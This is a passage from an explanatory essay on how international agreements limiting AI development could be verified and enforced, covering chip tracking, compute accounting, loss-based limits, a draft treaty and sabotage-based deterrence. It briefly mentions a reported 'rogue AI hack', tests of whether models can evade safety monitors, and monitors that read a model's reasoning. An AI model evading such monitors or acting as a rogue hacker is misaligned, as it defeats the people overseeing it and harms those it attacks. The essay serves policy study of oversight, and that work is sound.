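Even if inspectors meet the one-month goal, a country that has everything else ready could make the bomb parts before the month is up. And they miss their goals when a country shuts them out. They last checked Iran's highly enriched uranium in June 2025, so they are well over a year late.

To find out whether material has gone missing, inspectors draw up a balance for each plant:

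missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

When inspectors calculate how much plutonium is missing from a plant, the result is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the typical error in the calculation is 1 per cent of that, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they can raise an alarm only when more than about 132 kilograms seem to be missing. A government that diverted 8 kilograms would increase the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion only if it reached about 263 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs.

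The agency therefore supplements the balance at such plants with cameras, seals and more frequent stocktaking. Power stations are much easier to check because their fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count.

All of this applies only to material that a country has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency regularly checked Iraq's declared material and found nothing wrong, while Iraq worked on enrichment in other places, including other buildings at the same site. Since then the agency has asked countries to let its inspectors visit more places. The inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which can pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the enrichment equipment has gone.

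### Pathogens and a banned gas

Pathogens have no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in monitoring nuclear material, because they multiply. One vial and some fermenters are enough to grow a large amount within weeks, so a government could keep almost no stock until it wanted one. The same fermenters can make vaccines, and a small weapons laboratory has no furnace or chimney to distinguish it from a hospital laboratory. These difficulties are one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

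Purchases of supplies can sometimes reveal a secret programme. In 1995 United Nations inspectors asked why Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, in 1988. Iraq's hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, and the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law a month later revealed much of the rest of the programme. The inspectors noticed the discrepancy seven years after the imports, and a programme that bought less would have been harder to detect.

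A banned gas was much easier to detect. Factories once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, but it damages the ozone layer, so governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end its production worldwide by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Campaigners then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using it. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace between 40 and 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal plants, and emissions soon fell back.

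CFC-11 has no natural source, lasts about fifty years and spreads through the whole atmosphere. Scientists had measured it since the 1970s, so they knew what levels to expect. They could also sample the air in South Korea without anyone's permission and without learning Chinese military secrets, which avoided the transparency-security trade-off. But about six years passed between the start of the cheating and the first report of it. That delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly, whereas an outbreak from a leaked contagious germ would have ended or spread worldwide long before then.

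### What outsiders can observe of AI

AI resembles both nuclear material and pathogens. A finished model is a file that people can copy, much as they can grow more of a pathogen, but training a leading model requires an industrial plant. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in training. Training a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then take 10,000 chips about 290 days. With their cooling, the chips would draw around 14 megawatts, as much as 11,000 American homes. The building that houses them needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

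But many other buildings use a lot of electricity, so power use is only a clue. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking the chips instead. AI chips have fewer uses than electricity and are much bulkier than algorithms or data, which fit on a disk.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also prefers tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory. Searching for data centres may also become less useful, because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. But inspectors who start counting now must first find the chips that companies have already sold.

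Baker and colleagues divide the job into four checks, which they adapted from a scheme the IAEA uses. Each company or government that owns or uses a large number of AI chips would first declare, in confidence, where the chips are and what they have been doing. Inspectors would then check that:

1. The developer really did the work it declared.
2. That work obeyed the rules.
3. Nobody used the declared chips for anything else on a large scale.
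4. Nobody has a large collection of undeclared chips.

A well-informed cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation of each of the first three kinds but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, their chance of catching such a cheat is about 30 per cent. Spending more on the first three checks would not raise that chance, just as better stocktaking would not have found Iraq's undeclared enrichment work.

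### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks.

| Layer | What it records | What it could miss | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Traces of the work each chip does | Work on chips with weak or missing features | Basic versions do, but a capable government could probably defeat them |
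| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Chips without a tap | No; it needs research, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | How much work the chips do in total | Small jobs, which fall within the margin of error | Meters do, but not a secure system for this purpose |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Projects with few and loyal staff | Yes, in other fields, and countries could start soon |
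| Interviews with staff | What employees tell inspectors | Lies that the interviewer doesn't notice | Yes, in other fields |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepted messages reveal | Well-kept secrets | Yes |

The first layer relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Inspectors could approve software that keeps a record of the chip's work and signs it with a secret key. This method could give the most precise picture of all, but inspectors would have to trust whoever made the chips. A government is unlikely to trust chips that its rival designed. The method might also require replacing many older chips.

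Taps and sensors can go onto chips that companies already own. A tap copies the data that chips send one another, and a secure computer compares it with the declared work. A power meter, which is cruder, can show that a data centre was busy all month, and inspectors then check whether the declared work would have kept it that busy.

The last three layers need no new equipment. Training a leading model takes many people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues think this could provide some assurance with fairly little preparation, but they can't say how much assurance, since it depends on how loyal the staff are. Staff in a dictatorship, or in a small secret unit, may be too frightened to talk. At Sverdlovsk many people must have known about the missing filter, yet the truth took thirteen years to come out. A government that relies on intelligence may expose its spy by revealing its evidence,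 but other governments may not believe evidence they can't examine.

Several weak layers of detection can form a strong system. If each of the six has only a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation and they fail independently, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will detect it. More layers also make a false alarm more likely. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest country, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one will. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors respond in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, and only later demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. This makes false alarms less harmful but takes longer.

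The layers may also fail together, because a government that can silence its engineers can probably obstruct the people installing sensors too. The 95 per cent figure is therefore an upper limit for six such layers in practice, unless one layer tends to work when another fails.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in all this, but that until researchers make substantial progress, capable cheats will probably be able to get round the layers based on chips, taps and sensors. They found a plausible solution to every difficulty they identified, though many of the devices have not yet been built or tested.

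### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Inspectors could also learn too much at an AI data centre, which may hold a company's most valuable model and its customers' private data.

Baker and colleagues propose that both sides build a small computing centre together and inspect its hardware before using it. The developer sends in its model and data, the inspectors send in their tests, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise the chance of detection while revealing very little that could help an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a small version, using a feature called confidential computing to run private safety tests with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. The trial shows only that the method can work among participants who have no reason to sabotage one another.

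Such a centre hides the model but not the location of the developer's chips. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because each country also had submarines that could retaliate if it lost its bases, whereas a country that lost its data centres might lose the whole programme.

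### Which mechanisms are ready

Scher and Thiergart reviewed mechanisms for locating chips, showing that known chips are not training a large model, and making sure the right model is tested. They assumed that the violator would be a well-equipped government. They estimated that physical inspections could begin immediately, but that most of the other approaches would first need years of research.

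Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Timing a chip's replies to signals from several servers around the world could also help prove where it is. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method reveals less about a data centre than a visit does, but it depends on keeping the chip's secret key safe, and Scher and Thiergart think current chips would probably need better protection.

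Limiting the connections between chips is also promising. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chip answering a customer's question only has to send some text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. This needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read anybody's code. But they would have to keep watching the cables, and they would learn little about what the chips did within each group.

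A third mechanism is a secure processor that sits beside each chip and can take snapshots of the chip's memory. If somebody tampers with the processor, its case destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they did not predict that anybody would pay for the work.

Testing a model is harder than identifying it. Secure hardware could prove that inspectors have the same model that the public is using, but the tests may not reveal what the model can do, so an inspector could follow every procedure correctly and still approve a dangerous system. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as at an early stage.

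Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful, because inspectors with more access can often do without the missing technology. A government that lets foreigners inspect its data centres doesn't need chips that report their location. But rivals have usually refused that sort of access, so the technology may have to come first.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Inspectors could try to show that a data centre has too little time left over for a forbidden job, without identifying every job it ran. They would add up the hours its chips could have worked and subtract the hours they can account for.

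To check the declared hours, inspectors would re-run random samples of the work on trusted computers. If one in ten declared pieces of work is false, they would need to re-run about 22 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a false one. If one in a hundred is false, they would need to re-run about 230. Chips don't always give exactly the same answer twice, so inspectors would also have to allow small differences to avoid accusing honest developers.

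If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chip-hours in a data centre with 10,000 chips, the other 5 per cent could provide about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a month. At that rate, reaching 10<sup>25</sup>, the threshold in the American bill, would take more than a year and a half. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, it would take only about two months. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at plutonium plants, where a 1 per cent error is harmless if the plant is small but could hide enough plutonium for many bombs if it is large.

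Large data centres also leave less time for a warning. The run that kept 10,000 chips busy for 290 days would take 100,000 chips 29 days, so an annual inspection might find the finished model, and even a monthly one might come too late. Once training ended, somebody could copy the model elsewhere within hours. If the danger is an accident during training, inspectors would have to notice the run before it ended. Continuous monitoring is therefore much more useful here than at a power station, where the goal is to detect the diversion of used fuel within three months.

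### When algorithms improve

A fixed limit on training compute gets weaker as developers learn to do more with each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates these gains at about sixfold a year. The table applies this rate to a result that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, with the same chips as before.

| When | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
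|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10<sup>26</sup> | 290 days | 8 years |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 48 days | 16 months |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8 days | 80 days |

After three years, the requirement would be less than 1/200 of today's, compared with 1/16 at the rate Lamberth and Scharre reported for image recognition. Better chips would shorten the times further.

Negotiators could lower the limit every year to keep up with better algorithms, but the rule would then cover more and more harmless work. Within two years it would have to prohibit jobs that a thousand chips could finish in less than three months, and inspectors would need to visit many more companies and universities. A ban might slow the improvement in algorithms somewhat, because researchers use large computers to test new ones. But the improvement could speed up if AI systems do more of that research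 themselves.

Baker and colleagues don't think a limit on a particular amount of computing or a particular capability could last forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest systems while others prepare defences. States that needed more time to prepare could restrict chip manufacturing and perhaps the largest experiments on algorithms. This approach makes sense for dangers that have a defence, such as AI systems that attack software. For a superintelligence that armies could not resist, extra years would help only if somebody used them to learn how to control it.

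In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also thinks outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing such models take. A ban that began at 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not have covered most of the Claude models released that year.

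A writer on the forum LessWrong called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Some proposals would let developers publish better algorithms, assuming that inspectors were watching every computer powerful enough to exploit them. Publishing them would be dangerous if much smaller computers were enough. Another commenter replied that "most" means the strongest models may have used more. If a dangerous model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither knows how much compute the most dangerous models will need, but Kaplan's disclosure makes it likely that a limit must be lower, and inspections wider, than people assumed a year ago.

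### Measuring the model instead of the computing

A rule can be easy to check and still miss the danger it was meant to prevent. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this law, and state senator Scott Wiener considers the veto a mistake. Inspectors could have enforced the narrower law perfectly and still not learned of the hack.

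In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the model instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers' models by how well they predict text they have not seen. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, then:

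log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n*

A lower score is better. A score of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41 per cent, and 0.69 means about 50 per cent. Developers also call this score the pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a vast amount of text.

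*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects new "transformative capabilities" when models reach a score of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. For example, they might first need a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

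A limit on how well a model predicts text would not go out of date the way a compute limit does. If a better algorithm makes a model predict text as well with a sixth of the computing, its score is the same. But developers could reach the limit quite soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the scores of OpenAI's models, where lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one.

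Kaplan welcomes the data but thinks the measure is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses to show how much this omission matters. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests.

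| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could easily manipulate the measure. And if a limit covered only pretraining, developers would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead, which could make their models less safe.

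These figures are a strong objection to using the loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sensibly argues that the scores miss a great deal, since they barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He adds that they could still have given a useful warning in 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

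The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,950, their scores are 0.90 and 0.60. Only the second company would seem to have broken a limit of 0.70. Dividing the loss by the number of letters instead would remove this difference, as long as every company used the same passage and no model had seen it before.

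Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how it divides its computing power between different kinds of work. Outside evaluators working inside the company would check these figures.

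It might also be possible to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, while letting them use the rest for safety research or products. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, admit that the boundary between these uses is fuzzy. Where they are unsure, they would rather forbid harmless work than allow dangerous work. This reduces missed violations but increases false alarms, and a company that thought its safety research had been wrongly classed as forbidden would have good reason to complain.

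Inspectors can learn more about a model from any of these measures than from the number of operations, but the measures require a good deal of access. An evaluator needs the model itself to measure its loss, and has to be inside the company to learn how much of the research AI is doing. Chips and power lines are visible from further away and before training starts. Compute therefore works better as a reason to inspect a project than as a definition of what is dangerous. An evaluator inside Anthropic can't report on a laboratory that keeps evaluators out, and inspectors would still have to count chips to find that laboratory.

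## Enforcing a ban on AI against states that refuse it

Inspectors can report a violation, but somebody else has to stop it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept making bombs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how hard it is to keep a determined state in a treaty. A government could refuse a ban on AI just as openly by never signing it, withdrawing from it or sending the inspectors home.

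### Whether an enforcer needs the technology

Some people think the best way to control superintelligence is to build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead, give up part of it to work on safety, and then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. If only a country with superintelligence could enforce a ban on superintelligence, that country would have to break the ban before it could enforce it.

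A country could use sanctions, export controls, sabotage and ordinary bombs without owning a superintelligence, just as countries have used them against nuclear programmes without relying on nuclear weapons. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of those chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan has a leading AI developer, yet either could seriously delay a foreign AI project by blocking these exports. Smugglers do evade export controls, and Scher and colleagues think they have probably brought between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China.

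A ban on superintelligence would leave existing AI in place, so an enforcer could still use today's models to search satellite photographs or protect its own computers.

All these tools work best on an unfinished project. A finished superintelligence might defend itself or its owner against them. An enforcer with its own superintelligence might then do better, if it could control that superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack before the United States finished its superintelligence. The plan also assumes that the United States could then frighten the Chinese government into accepting its rules, or overthrow it, without intolerable losses.

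### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group whose founder and president co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to control it, which might take decades.

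They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that almost every other country would join. The two countries would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and the council could admit other powerful states later. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the rules.

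The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Over 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Forbidden |
| Training a new model | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve |
| Training a new model | Under 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Allowed without inspection |
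| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in a declared and monitored building |

The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them extensively. The technical body could make exceptions for safe work, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

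The limit on chips fits the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A small company with 16 chips could therefore train small models freely, but it would need years to train a forbidden one.

The draft also makes violations easier to prove. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and inspectors could hardly test for that ability. But it treats any unauthorised work above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what a developer intended.

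### Restrictions on research

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given result falls to a third each year. After two years, 16 chips could do in 81 days what takes them two years now. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, they could do it in 20 days. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

1. Better methods of training general-purpose AI.
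2. Methods of training a model across many scattered sites.
3. Better ways of manufacturing AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body had prohibited. Scientists could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as discovering drugs, if it did not bring superintelligence closer.

To check this, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments did something similar from 1994, when an international centre began paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on an entirely new kind of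 AI would be hard to find, because they might need only ordinary computers.

### States that stay out, leave or cheat

Members would not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still rent computing power in member states, where inspectors would monitor its use. Being allowed to own AI chips would therefore be a reward for joining, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members access to civilian nuclear power.

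A member could withdraw after a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or destroy its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would refuse. The clause is still useful because a refusal would warn everyone else.

To uncover secret projects, the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It also provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

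The Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection unanimously. If American spies suspected a laboratory in China, the Chinese government could block an inspection. Bernard Baruch tried to abolish this kind of veto in 1946. The draft partly makes up for it by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and letting any member act on credible evidence without the council's permission.

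### From sanctions to force

Enforcement under the draft starts with diplomacy, trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, a member may take "Protective Actions", which could include sabotaging a project through its computers, seizing chips or bombing the hardware.

These actions would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the threat as an excuse to annex territory or change a government. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards. Other members would promise not to treat an attack that followed these rules as aggression.

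Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. But the attacker would judge the evidence for itself, as the United States did before it invaded Iraq in 2003, and the council could not condemn an attack by the United States or China without the attacker's vote. The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training an AI model is not an armed attack.

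A member country could also break the limit on training before it had to answer a complaint. The draft lets members keep their chips, because people get a lot of value from existing AI services. By the drafters' figures, a country that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under three hours and reach a hundred times the limit in twelve days. The procedure for settling disputes gives a suspected country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

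Slow connections between the chips would give the other members more time. Scher and colleagues also suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. If everybody destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The drafters decided that the extra safety did not clearly justify this destruction.

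### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues describe one possible route in six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure lines between officials, tell each other about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
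5. Researchers use the time to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it carefully.

The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

The drafters acknowledge weaknesses in their plan. Countries would lose the benefits of better AI, and the United States would lose its lead. Inspectors might leak secrets, and a government could abuse its new power to watch researchers. Groups of fewer than a hundred chips might be very hard to find. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs, so the plan's limits are guesses. Above all, the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

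Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically good enough if governments adopted it at once. It is probably less adequate now, because they chose the limits for the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve about eleven times as much in December 2026 as in August 2025. Governments would need to set lower limits, which would be harder to check.

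A coalition to enforce the ban would be strong against a country such as North Korea or Iran, but it can't exist unless the United States and China both want it. If one of them refuses the ban, the other has to decide alone what to do.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose an answer for rival great powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They think a treaty without a threat of force would be toothless, because armies want the very capabilities that it would forbid. They would rather rely on each country's fear that its rivals will sabotage a bid for superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war. Their argument runs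 roughly as follows:

1. Rivals will see such a project as a threat to their survival. If it succeeds, its owner may dominate them, and if its owner loses control, everyone may die.
2. They can observe the project.
3. They can disable it.
4. The country that is building it will believe that they are willing to do so.
5. Therefore it will hold back, or its rivals will stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position, but they want governments to make the standoff safer. They propose that countries tell one another how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to last only until states can check on one another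 better.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM requires a country to act before anyone has attacked it. Critics have challenged all four premises, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to several of them.

### Whether rivals would feel threatened

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would necessarily let one country dominate the rest. AI might improve steadily, so that nobody gets far ahead, or a rival might steal the leading model. Nuclear weapons might still deter an attack, because a country could protect enough of them to retaliate. Even if superintelligence would be decisive, a government might not realise this in time, or be sure enough to risk a war. At present most people consider training a model normal and firing missiles at a data centre outrageous.

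Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could suddenly become a very large one. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs a better one. They also think spies and military hackers will take an interest in foreign AI projects without much prompting, and that public opinion will change as the danger becomes clearer.

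This reply is convincing about espionage but less so about military attacks, because an intelligence agency can watch a foreign project at little risk, while a president who orders an attack on one may start a war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take such a risk again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. They also quote President Trump saying that whoever wins AI wins, which suggests that at least one leader takes the stakes seriously.

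Theft also affects the risk of accidents. A country that steals its rival's model restores the balance of power without a fight, but then there are two copies that could escape.

### Whether rivals could see it coming

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons why rivals might misjudge each other's progress:

- They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American rivals.
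- A breakthrough might happen faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories are working on AI at many sites.
- Spies who are watching a project may also steal from it, so the country they are watching has good reason to expel them and hide more.

David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft agreement, raises a different problem in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat fully automated AI research as the point when rivals should act. Abecassis thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could act, and that developers will approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages might already be visible, since AI agents now do so much of the engineering. No government has attacked anyone in response, as one would expect if Abecassis is right.

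Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require an exact line. The United States has never specified how severe a cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has used one to take down its power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". But courts decide what "reasonable" means, and no court can tell the United States and China how much automated research is too much.

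Abecassis also says the argument is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but a country that cannot see what its rival is doing will not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can start with espionage and develop into inspections. This could work with a rival that is fairly easy to spy on. But as Arnold notes, Western laboratories have been much easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, so China would start with better information.

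### Whether sabotage would be enough

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a large AI project is very hard to protect. No country can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground takes three to five times as long.

Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project rather than end it, as do Wildeford and Delaney. A developer could go back to an earlier version of its model, rebuild what it had lost or move the work elsewhere. The Stuxnet computer worm, the best-known sabotage of Iran's enrichment programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

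Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies in an imagined crisis. In *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but Abecassis never saw spying, hacking or even air strikes stop AI development altogether. Abecassis admits that this is a small sample. The results also depend partly on what the games' designers believed about sabotage.

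The threat of delay may be too weak when the prize is so large. Suppose a government values superintelligence at a hundred times what the project costs and cares only about the average result. It will go ahead if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, so its rivals can deter it only if they are over 99 per cent likely to stop it. A cautious government might give up sooner, especially if it feared a wider war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND add that a country loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope they fail.

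Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A developer that fears sabotage must spend time and money on protection. It may choose less provocative methods, and if it ignores several warnings, other countries will know what sort of government they are dealing with. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it gives up much of the original promise that no country would dare to try to build superintelligence.

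### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney's strongest objection is that fear of retaliation might deter sabotage. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation and hiding its projects. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

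Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which aimed to stop the programme rather than punish an attack.

The proponents' own examples partly support the critics. If a vague nuclear threat has protected the American power grid from hackers, it might also protect American data centres. Anonymous sabotage may slow a project down, but it can't show how determined a particular country is, as the series of warnings is meant to. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The threat of force did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment, so Israel and the United States had to use force.

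### Accidents under the two schemes

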